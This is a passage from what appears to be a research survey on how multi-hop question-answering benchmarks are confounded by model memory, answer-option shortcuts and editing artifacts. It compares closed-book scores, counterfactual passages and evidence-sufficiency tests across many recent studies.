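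This doesn't necessarily break the builders' rule, because Han and colleagues group questions by the titles of their supporting documents, while Trivedi and colleagues compared paragraphs. One Wikipedia article can supply different paragraphs to each set, so a model could still learn something about a person or place from the training paragraph that helps with the other paragraph. The effect should be much weaker than with the random split, where whole steps and their answers recurred. Comparing a trained model's scores on the 1,424 separate questions and the other 993 would give a first estimate of the effect's size, provided the two groups were matched for difficulty.

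## Language models answering multi-hop questions from memory

In 2022, a model trained on MuSiQue's questions without the passages scored 4.6 F1. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores 37.6 without them. Much of the difference comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That collection almost certainly includes Wikipedia, which supplied the passages for MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A model can therefore draw on information from the passages even when they are not in its input.

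Chen and Durrett's small no-context network probably did well on WikiHop because of a regularity in the questions and candidates. A large language model can answer a question without the passages even when the question has no such flaw, because it has already learned the fact. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that the questions are flawed.

### Three ways to know an answer

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model could produce this answer from memory in three ways:

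- It has memorized the benchmark item, perhaps because a website reproduced the question with its answer.
- It knows the year of birth and the host of the 1984 Games, and combines the two facts.
- It has a direct link from Johansson to the United States, because the two names often occur together.

The direct link gives the right answer only because Johansson happens to be American. It would give the wrong answer for Venus Williams, who is also American but was born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games. A model that combines the facts would get both questions right, doing the reasoning that a multi-hop test is meant to require but without reading the context. A closed-book score doesn't distinguish this model from one that uses the direct link.

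Researchers have mostly looked for memorized items in other kinds of test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam-style questions. Rewording the questions less directly lowered the models' average accuracy by 20 points in law and ethics, the worst-affected subjects. A second method, TS-Guessing, hides part of an item and has the model fill it in. On average it flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions, which the paper takes as strong evidence that the models had memorized the vast majority of them. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a model can sometimes work out a plausible missing option, and indirect wording can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original. The two methods also gave conflicting results for DeepSeek-R1, which lost little accuracy after the rewording but had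 a flagging rate of 86% on science and technology questions.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks without giving it any text. The last column shows its score on the same questions with their search method, which splits a question into smaller ones when the passages it finds are not enough.

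| Benchmark | Closed-book, exact match | Closed-book, F1 | With search, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 39.7 | 77.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.1 | 28.8 | 73.4 |
| MuSiQue | 13.1 | 21.7 | 57.2 |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini gets about half of its F1 without any text. However, the ranking of the three benchmarks by closed-book F1 is a poor guide to how much the model remembers. 2WikiMultiHopQA has many two-way choices, and the question-only model of 2022 scored 27.0 on it, so GPT-4o-mini's closed-book score of 28.8 could be mostly guesswork. Its 21.7 on MuSiQue is the lowest of the three closed-book scores, but it is better evidence of stored knowledge because the same kind of question-only model scored only 4.6 on that benchmark.

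In the same paper, GPT-5 scored 37.6 F1 and 25.0 exact match on MuSiQue from memory. This was slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's 34.9 F1 and 24.4 exact match when it could search all 139,416 MuSiQue passages using IRCoT, an established method that alternates between reasoning and searching. GPT-5 is much larger than GPT-4o-mini and normally works through intermediate steps before it answers, so a year of progress is not the only reason for the gap between their closed-book scores. Models released since GPT-5 may well score higher.

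Memory also affects scores when a model has a search tool. Kim and colleagues noticed that GPT-5's search queries often included bridge entities that no retrieved passage had mentioned. They used GPT-4o-mini for their main comparisons partly for this reason, since a stronger model's accuracy is a poorer measure of how well the search works. To check that GPT-4o-mini was not relying on memory, they required it to cite a document for each answer. Its F1 on 634 MuSiQue questions barely changed, from 61.9 to 61.7. This shows that supporting documents were usually available, but a model can also cite a document for an answer it already knew.

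*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a very different result. Without documents, every model tested had an exact match near zero on two-, three- and four-hop MuSiQue questions. The paper concludes that the models rely on the documents and not on memorized knowledge. But most of them answered "Unanswerable", so the experiment measured their tendency to answer as well as their knowledge. A model that declines to answer without documents may still use memorized knowledge when it has them. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did not usually decline and still got almost nothing right. It has only 7 billion parameters and has probably memorized far fewer of the facts than GPT-5.

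Closed-book F1 can also rise without any new knowledge of the relevant facts. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, on 80,000 multi-hop questions about legal contracts. Its closed-book F1 on questions about contracts outside the training data rose from 21.66% to 38.58%. Training on one set of contracts can't teach a model the particular terms of another, although many contracts share standard clauses. On HotpotQA, the improvement was only about 0.56%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly learned the style of legal answers. Style affects F1 less on HotpotQA because its answers are short.

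### Why an unchanged benchmark becomes easier

Suppose a model knows each fact in a chain with the same probability, independently of the others, and always combines the facts correctly. Its expected closed-book accuracy is then that probability multiplied by itself once for each additional hop:

| Chance of knowing each fact | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
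| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

When the share of facts a model knows rises from 50% to 90%, its closed-book score on four-hop questions rises more than tenfold. Long chains are therefore hard to answer closed-book at first but quickly become easier as models learn more, even though the benchmark's text stays the same. The table only illustrates the pattern, because real facts are not independent and direct links can raise the score further.

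The same calculation helps explain why the models Tao and colleagues tested still answered 65.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly with one supporting paragraph removed. A model then has to recall only the missing fact, because the remaining paragraphs supply the others. If it can recall 70% of the facts, it could answer about 70% of three-hop questions with one paragraph missing, but only 34% with no passages. A model with a low closed-book score may therefore still use memory often in the ordinary test.

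*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found the same erosion in benchmarks for search agents, which are language models that look for information on the web. Many of the questions in these benchmarks require several steps, though they are not reading tests. Six recent models answered questions from four such benchmarks without tools. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, where questions are meant to require persistent searching, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%.

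As the paper points out, this need not mean that the models had seen the test items, because general knowledge is enough if it covers the facts in the question. To test models beyond that knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on a little-known fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model they tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed a similar amount of effort for both. Future models will train on text from those 90 days, so the new questions will also become answerable from memory.

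### Combining facts that do not occur together

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can combine facts from memory when no direct link is available. They searched 4.8 billion documents for the subject and answer of each question, and dropped the question if both occurred in the same document. The Johansson question would be dropped. The documents stand in for the models' training data, which developers rarely publish. The researchers also removed questions whose answers a model could guess, for instance because one answer is much more common than the others. This left 7,232 cases.

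They then took questions where a model knew both separate facts, and compared having it answer immediately with letting it write out intermediate steps first (a chain of thought). GPT-4o succeeded on 7.6% of the questions when it answered immediately and on 92.8% with a chain of thought. On data that allowed shortcuts, the success rate for immediate answers was about three times higher.

Results varied widely with the type of bridge entity, which a single average for two-hop reasoning does not show. The best models combined the facts in about 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

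In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) infer from the effect of removing shortcuts that much of the apparent ability is illusory. That is a fair reading of the immediate answers, but it doesn't fit the 92.8%, which shows that GPT-4o had the facts and could combine them once it wrote down the intermediate answer. Closed-book scores on HotpotQA or MuSiQue therefore depend as much on how the model answers as on what it knows. A model that reasons in writing can get a high score without any direct links.

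The filter could make estimates of models' ability to combine facts too high or too low. A model may have been trained on text outside the 4.8 billion documents in which the subject and answer appear together, or it may guess a person's country from the form of the name. The filter also tends to remove famous subjects, because they appear alongside many other names. If models combine facts about famous subjects more easily, results on the remaining questions will understate their ability.

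Newer models are better at answering without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro immediately gave the right answer to 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. The questions differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable, but for at least some models, a number as the bridge is clearly no longer an obstacle.

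### When a model knows both facts and still fails

A model can know every fact a question requires and still answer it wrongly without the context. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught language models invented facts, which rules out memorized answers and direct links. Without a chain of thought, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which shows that models can carry out two steps without writing anything down. They failed to combine two invented facts, but this may be partly due to the artificial training, since real facts appear in many different texts and invented ones in only a few.

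In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer network they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The network learned every individual fact and some two-hop combinations. It could then solve new combinations if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training examples. Its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it was trained, when the second fact had appeared only in isolation.

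The cause seems to be that the network's upper layers never learn to look up facts. For the Olympics question, the lower layers would find the year 1984, and the upper layers would then have to look up who hosted the Games that year. But when the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the output went through the same layers a second time, the network solved all the types of combination. Writing out the intermediate answer probably helps language models for a similar reason, because the year becomes part of the input and the second step is then an ordinary single-fact question. Large models train on far more varied text than this network did, so this may explain only some of their failures.

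### No passage and the wrong passage

*NovelHopQA* includes a more careful closed-book check than most benchmarks. Its questions are about 83 public-domain novels. Seven models answered 100 questions at each of four hop levels, both with no passage and with an unrelated passage from *The Secret Garden*. The unrelated passage helps rule out the possibility that models fail only because a prompt without a passage is unusual.

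| Hops | No context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4% to 7% | 4% to 7% |
| Two | 3% to 5% | 3% to 6% |
| Three | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |
| Four | 1% to 2% | 1% |

The two conditions are practically indistinguishable, since one percentage point equals one question. When given 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the right novel, the same models averaged between 74% and 86%, depending on the number of hops. The benchmark's builders conclude that its questions test reading rather than memory.

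The result supports a narrower claim because the questions often don't identify their novels. One sample question asks what object "she" found in the attic, and someone who knows the book by heart could not answer it without being told which book it is. Novels like these are freely available online, so the models have probably seen many of them in training. In the ordinary test, the long excerpt makes the novel easy to recognize, so a model could draw on what it remembers of the plot. A better control would give the title and author but no text.

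Irrelevant text also made no difference here because the models' scores were already too low to fall much. *LiveBrowseComp* found a large drop where scores started higher. It used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, removed every document that supported the right answer, and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper argues that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. Some may also have declined to give an answer they could not support. In either case, a low score with the wrong text doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

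### Filtering out what models already know

Another approach is to delete the questions that models can answer closed-book. For *RECON*, Arya (2026) built 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. Three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried each question without the file. Arya dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

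A computer program invented the events in the case files, so no model could have known them from pretraining. The 190 questions must have been answerable by guessing, perhaps with general knowledge of how such investigations go. Luck can explain many of them, since the same two-out-of-three rule would remove 15.6% of four-option questions by chance. RECON's exact chance level is unclear because it mixes several question formats, some much harder to guess.

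The rule also lets through many questions it is meant to catch. If each of the three models has a 50% chance of answering a question closed-book, independently of the others, the question gets through half the time. Even at 70%, it gets through 22% of the time. Repeated attempts would catch more of these questions, but they would not catch a question for which a model can recall three of the four facts and needs only one passage to supply the last. They would also miss facts that a model can recall only after a passage mentions a name.

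Filtering can also bias a benchmark against the models used as filters. Arya tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the three filter models, on the remaining questions. Deleting the questions these two could guess should lower their scores more than those of models that weren't used as filters. GPT-5.1 still had the highest overall score of any system that worked from the case files, but the effect could change the order in a close ranking.

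Models that weren't used to filter a benchmark may recall or guess different answers from those that were. On the version of QuALITY that Eltahir and colleagues filtered, a fourth model still beat chance without the passages. The difference grows as new models appear. MuSiQue's filter, for example, used Longformer, which could recall far fewer facts than GPT-5 can. Repeating the filter with each new model would help, but it would change the set of questions each time, making scores from different years harder to compare, and would leave a growing share of obscure facts. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the questions fixed and reporting each model's closed-book score beside its score with the passages. To test models on facts they could not have learned, researchers have to invent or alter the text.

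## Reasoning models on multiple-choice tests with parts removed

On a multiple-choice test, a language model can use the list of options as well as its memory. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may show how they used the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied the steps that models wrote when they saw the options but not the question.

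Twelve models answered 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects), which test knowledge rather than reading. The models saw the answer options with or without the question, and answered with or without written reasoning. All of them beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%.

Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models had the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they had just the options. These are some of the options-only scores on ARC:

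| Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% |

Having GPT-5 Mini reason for longer made little further difference.

### Guessing the missing question

To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning records from ARC by strategy, and a second checked a sample. They found five strategies:

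| Strategy | Example from a model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the options | Needing energy to survive is true of all living things |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

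A model's guess at the question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This contrast doesn't show that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model could pick an option first and then invent a question to fit it. If the option was right, the invented question would tend to resemble the real one. Records that included a guess at the question were also no more likely to end in a right answer than records without one.

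Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the written reasoning reflects how the models choose. When the models reasoned, they mostly kept the answer they had given without reasoning. GPT-5 could identify a model's choice from its reasoning alone more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added something odd to the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. The researchers call the written reasoning "soft evidence". That seems right, because the models scored almost as well without writing out any reasoning, so some of it may justify a choice instead of producing it.

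A model might also remember the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and had them reconstruct each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat a match as a possible sign of memorization, because a specific patient's case is hard to guess, whereas Balepur and colleagues treat it mainly as inference. Neither team can rule out the other explanation. But memory of the exact questions can't account for most of the medical scores, because most of the questions each model answered correctly were ones it could not reconstruct.

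### When success on part of the input is legitimate

Balepur and colleagues argue that choosing the right answer without seeing the question does not always mean that the test or the model is flawed. Ruling out an option because spiders don't eat grass takes the kind of knowledge that ARC tests. Inferring a plausible question from four options may take more skill than answering the original question.

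The researchers accept that other strategies are a problem. One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong. They recommend reading the models' reasoning to find such questions and then making the options more alike.

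Whether a strategy is legitimate depends on what the test measures. Knowing that Mumbai is in India is the right way to answer a geography question, but it is a shortcut in WikiHop. When a reading-comprehension test is given without its passages, the model has to guess what they say rather than what the question is. Even skillful inference of this kind bypasses the reading that the test is supposed to measure, so defending it as a legitimate strategy mostly fails for reading comprehension.

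It works better for the multi-hop part of the task, because a model that combines two remembered facts has still done the reasoning. The model's success is legitimate if a researcher wants to measure how well models combine facts from any source, but not if the facts have to come from the supplied text.

Srikanth and Rudinger's earlier point, that a model able to answer without the passages may still use them, applies to reading tests unchanged.

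### Options before or after the reasoning

Even when a model can see the question, it may work backwards from the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much this helps, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It compared models' accuracy when they saw the options before reasoning with their accuracy when they had to produce the answer without any options.

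Some improvement is inevitable, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess from the list. Let *k* be the number of options, *A* the accuracy with options and *F* the accuracy without them. A model that guesses at random whenever it would otherwise be wrong scores *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. The researchers call the rest of the improvement exploitation:

*E* = *A* − [ *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k* ]

If a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four, guessing would bring it to 70%, so *E* is 20 points.

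Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher with the answer options than without them, well beyond what guessing would add. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it already scored 77.3% without the options. The comparison covers only questions whose answers a program could grade, and strict grading may have marked some correct free-text answers wrong. When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, the innocent explanation that it had worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option applied in only about 23% of cases.

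In the medical study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options. Guessing among four options on the remaining questions would raise 50.9% to about 63%, still 19 points below the accuracy with options. Some of that gap may come from questions that are unclear without their options.

Raman and colleagues also tried showing the options only after a model had finished reasoning, then requiring it to name a letter immediately. They concluded that multiple-choice scores are still a good guide to free-text performance under this rule. The rule is hard to enforce on models that always reason before answering, because they can start reasoning again once they see the options. The researchers could enforce it on the Qwen3 models by switching reasoning off for the second step. These models gained more from seeing the options early than any non-reasoning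 model did, even after adjusting for what they could get from the options alone.

"Exploitation" is too negative a word for some of this behavior. Substituting each option into an equation is a sound way to solve it, although it's easier than finding the solution from scratch. In a multi-hop test, the concern is that each option gives the model a possible end to the chain of facts, so it can search backwards from there. A test builder could have the model read the passages and give a final answer before it sees the options. The model could still answer from memory, so the test would also need a run without the passages.

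Changing the options helped less consistently. In one version, "no other option is correct" replaced the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest. When models saw only the options, this cut the lead of reasoning models over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. MMLU-Pro, a later version of MMLU with ten harder options instead of four, usually reduced what models could get from the options alone but did not eliminate it. Two Mistral models did better relative to chance with ten options than with four.

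### Flagging questions by vote

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between good and bad strategies to check questions automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. The tool flags a question if the majority answer is right but the guessed question does not match the original. GPT-5 and human annotators agreed on 82% of 271 decisions about whether a guessed question matched the original.

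The second condition greatly reduces the number of questions flagged. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the three models' vote was right on 83% of items without the question, but the tool flagged only 6%. The team concludes that accuracy without the question greatly overstates how common shortcuts are.

Luck complicates the reading of these rates. As with the filters for QuALITY and RECON, independent guessing would give a correct majority on 15.6% of four-option questions, and the guessed questions would rarely match. Real models don't guess independently, but this gives a rough standard for comparison:

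| Test | Options | Flagged | Correct majority by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 12% | 15.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 12% | 2.8% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 31% | 15.6% |

Luck could explain most of the flags on MMLU but not on the other two tests. A language model generated MMLU-Pro's extra options, and the tool classified wrong options as implausible more often in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU (17% against 7%).

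Lucky guesses would also help explain why the flagged questions were not easier overall. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models given the full question averaged about 77% on both flagged and unflagged questions. Removing the flagged ones left the ranking of the models unchanged.

In a version of this check for reading tests, benchmark builders would do better to count every correct answer above chance, whatever the reasoning behind it. If a model correctly infers what the missing passages say, the question is still answerable without reading them.

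### Long documents left out

*LongBench v2* includes such a count. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, collected 503 four-option questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Of these, 125 require information from several documents. The builders rejected questions that three models all answered correctly with the text, but they did not filter out questions that models could answer without it. They later tested five models both ways:

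| Model | All questions, with text | All questions, without | Multi-document, with text | Multi-document, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 33.1% | 44.0% | 25.6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4% | 30.0% | 35.2% | 31.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 25.8% | 30.4% | 26.4% |

Bai and colleagues describe most of the scores without the text as comparable to random guessing, which would score 25%. This is fair for the multi-document questions, where even 31.2% could be luck because there are only 125 questions. It fits GPT-4o's score on the whole test less well, since its margin above chance without the text was about a third of its margin with the text. Part of that remaining margin could come from a tendency to choose certain letters, because always choosing C would score about 30%.

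Most of the excess comes from questions about a single document, on which GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. The builders suggest that some of the novels and other documents were in the models' training data. Questions that compare several documents may be harder to answer without the text because a model must have memorized more than one document.

The two smallest models scored only about 4 points higher with the text than without it. They could barely use the text, so their low scores without it are weak evidence about whether the benchmark requires reading it.

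*EpiQAL* (2026) tests models on epidemiology questions based on documents. On its factual questions, the average exact-match score fell much further, from 0.78 with the document to 0.12 with only the question and options. On another part of the test, models still averaged about 0.35 without the document, which the paper attributes to information in the options.

Scores on *LongBench v2* have since risen. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with the full text. On the multi-document questions, a system of cooperating agents in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reached 60.1% with GPT-5.4 and 67.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Neither paper reports a run without the documents. The 2024 results can't be used instead, because newer models may remember more of the documents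 and infer more from the answer options.

Belcak and colleagues also had the models search the text and read short extracts instead of reading it all. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They told the models to look up the names and claims each option depends on, so the options helped the models decide what to read.

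## Counterfactual passages and the traces of editing

Instead of deleting the passages, researchers can change the facts in them. If the passages in the Mumbai question placed the city in Peru, a model that used them would answer Peru, while a model that relied on memory would still answer India. Researchers can also invent all the people and places, so that a model can't answer from memory. Both methods keep readable names in the text, unlike placeholder masking, and neither needs a closed-book filter to find the questions a model can already answer. Srikanth and Rudinger applied the first method to natural language inference by editing the premises.

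### False facts about real people and places

For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from 300 Wikipedia passages. They used a language model to replace names and key phrases, and translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. After people checked the passages, the model wrote 900 new questions with two to four hops, along with the single-hop questions that make up each one.

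GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on HotpotQA and 62.8 on CofCA's two-hop questions. These are different questions, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with memory. A closer comparison used two-hop questions on another 300 passages, all from HotpotQA, at each stage of rewriting:

| Passages | GPT-4, F1 | o1-preview, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6 | 86.9 |
| Names and phrases replaced | 70.5 | 78.4 |
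| Also translated and translated back | 67.3 | 74.7 |

Replacing the facts lowered both models' scores by about 8 points, and the translation lowered them by another 3 or 4. The translation was not meant to change any facts, so the second drop suggests that rewriting makes questions harder in other ways. Translation errors could be one cause.

Wu and colleagues also argue that models often reach correct answers through incorrect chains. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the two-hop questions correctly, and on 36.3% it got both the final answer and the two single-hop questions right. About four-fifths of its correct answers therefore came with a correct chain. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the share was less than half.

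*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps MuSiQue's questions but changes the chains of facts behind them. For example, one question asks what currency is used where Billy Giles died. Fictional names would replace Belfast, Northern Ireland and pound sterling, so the rewritten passages might state that Giles died in Corvale, Corvale is in Eastmere and Eastmere's currency is the lumen. For each hop, a language model also writes a false chain that departs from the true one at that hop and ends at a wrong answer. The table gives exact-match scores.

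| Input | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Rewritten passages | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten passages and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| Question only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bottom row confirms that models cannot recall an invented answer from memory. The 47.7 is probably a mistake. Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's score on the full test as 44.3, which fits its scores for two, three and four hops (44.9, 45.1 and 40.7). If 44.3 is right, the false chains lower Gemini's score by about 7 points instead of 3.

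### When a model doesn't believe the passage

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the drop in score from original to rewritten passages is the part that came from memory. They built two collections of documents with the same structure and sentences, one with real names and one with invented names. In one pair of questions, the first is about the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the second is the same question about Derek Veylan, who was born in the fictional city of Metronis.

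On 1,200 such pairs, models scored about 20 F1 closed-book with real names and close to 0 with invented ones. But when they were given ten documents that included all the relevant ones, they did as well or better with invented names. When they had to search for the documents, they scored higher with real names, largely because the search found the right documents more often.

CRiT-QA differs from this by keeping Billy Giles's real name, so its passages contradict facts that a model may know. Some of the lost points may therefore come from that conflict, and some from flaws in the rewritten text.

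How a model handles a conflict between a passage and what it already knows depends partly on its instructions. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a chosen wrong answer, then tested 15 systems on questions each had answered correctly without passages. One instruction made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let the model overrule them.

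The systems gave the edited answer more often under the stricter instruction, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points depending on the dataset. They still gave it for only about 37% of the HotpotQA questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 gave it about 20% of the time under the stricter instruction and 8% under the other.

A test with false facts would count most of the other responses as failures, although a model may have read the passage and rejected it. Wu and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both told models to answer only from the context, but the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A low score on a counterfactual test therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored the passage, though a high score is better evidence that the model used it.

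### Invented news

Invented entities avoid this conflict because a model has learned no facts about them. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates fictional characters, articles about them and questions on demand. For *NeoQA* (2025), Glockner, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 15 series of ten news events each, write 1,800 articles about them and compose questions. To keep the plots from following real events, they had a program pick at random from several continuations that the model proposed for each story.

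One NeoQA question asks what doubt the author of an investigation linked to #SourcingScandal raised about a certification program. One article names the author as Selvia Renek, and another reports that Renek doubted the program would be robust enough. Each question has seven options, including "unanswerable", which is correct if a necessary article is missing.

The best model in the main experiments, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 79.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly with complete evidence. When some of the evidence was missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 41.7% of the time. Models were worst at detecting a missing bridge entity. In those cases, 70% to 91% of their errors, depending on the model, were the answer that would have been correct with all the articles. This resembles the disconnected reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues found on HotpotQA, but here the missing link can't have come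 from memory.

NeoQA's invented facts prevent recall, but its multi-hop questions still have a strong candidate prior. With no articles and four options, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of a sample of these questions correctly, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways in the multi-hop options. They suspect that a language model assigns the correct options a higher probability because a similar model wrote them.

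Newer models handle irrelevant articles better. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, models that wrote out their reasoning did about as well when the two useful documents were mixed with 16 distractors as when they were given alone. Recognizing missing evidence is a separate task, which researchers now test directly.

### How missing evidence gives itself away

In a test of evidence sufficiency, a system judges whether the passages are enough to answer a question, without having to answer it. Test builders must create incomplete sets of passages, and their method can reveal which sets are incomplete.

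Han and colleagues detected missing passages in MuSiQue with a classifier that used only surface features, such as the passages' length and the words they share with the question. They report its performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which they define as the share of questions for which the complete set of passages scores higher than the incomplete one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

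| How the incomplete set was made | AUC from surface features |
|---|---|
| All supporting passages removed | 0.959 |
| One supporting passage removed | 0.922 |
| Bridge entity's name replaced in one passage | 0.568 |

Replacing a name looks safer than swapping a whole passage for a distractor, because it hardly changes these features. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, swapped passages in HotpotQA and tested a rule that finds the passage with the fewest important words from the question. The rule ranked the complete set of passages above the altered one in 94.1% of pairs, because the distractor usually matched the question less well than the passage it replaced.

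GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored only 76.4% on the same pairs when asked whether the evidence was sufficient. Its yes-or-no answers often tied, so the comparison somewhat understates its performance. Still, a system could score higher on this test by counting words than by attempting the task.

Adding the same 20 passages to both sets reduced the word-counting rule's score to 51.0%, but a classifier that saw the passages without the question still scored 74.3%. On MuSiQue's own unanswerable twins, without extra passages, a similar classifier scored 75.9%, so those twins also differ from the answerable versions in ways unrelated to the question. NeoQA showed much weaker traces of editing, at 56.8%.

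### Three versions of one question

Han and colleagues built ChainCheck to find out whether replacing a name creates a shortcut too. Each question comes with an original set of passages and two edited ones. For the question of when Radiohead's singer was born, they could look like this, with Adam Reed as the substitute:

| Version | First passage | Second passage | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
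| Original | Thom Yorke sings in Radiohead | Thom Yorke was born in 1968 | Yes |
| Consistent | Adam Reed sings in Radiohead | Adam Reed was born in 1968 | Yes |
| Broken | Thom Yorke sings in Radiohead | Adam Reed was born in 1968 | No |

The consistent version is false, but its passages still connect, so a system that follows the chain should score it above the broken version. Any system that reacts to edited text will score the consistent version below the original.

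Writing AUC(X > Y) for how often version X scores higher than version Y, the measures are:

ordinary score = AUC(original > broken)

chain effect = AUC(consistent > broken) − 0.5

edit effect = AUC(original > consistent) − 0.5

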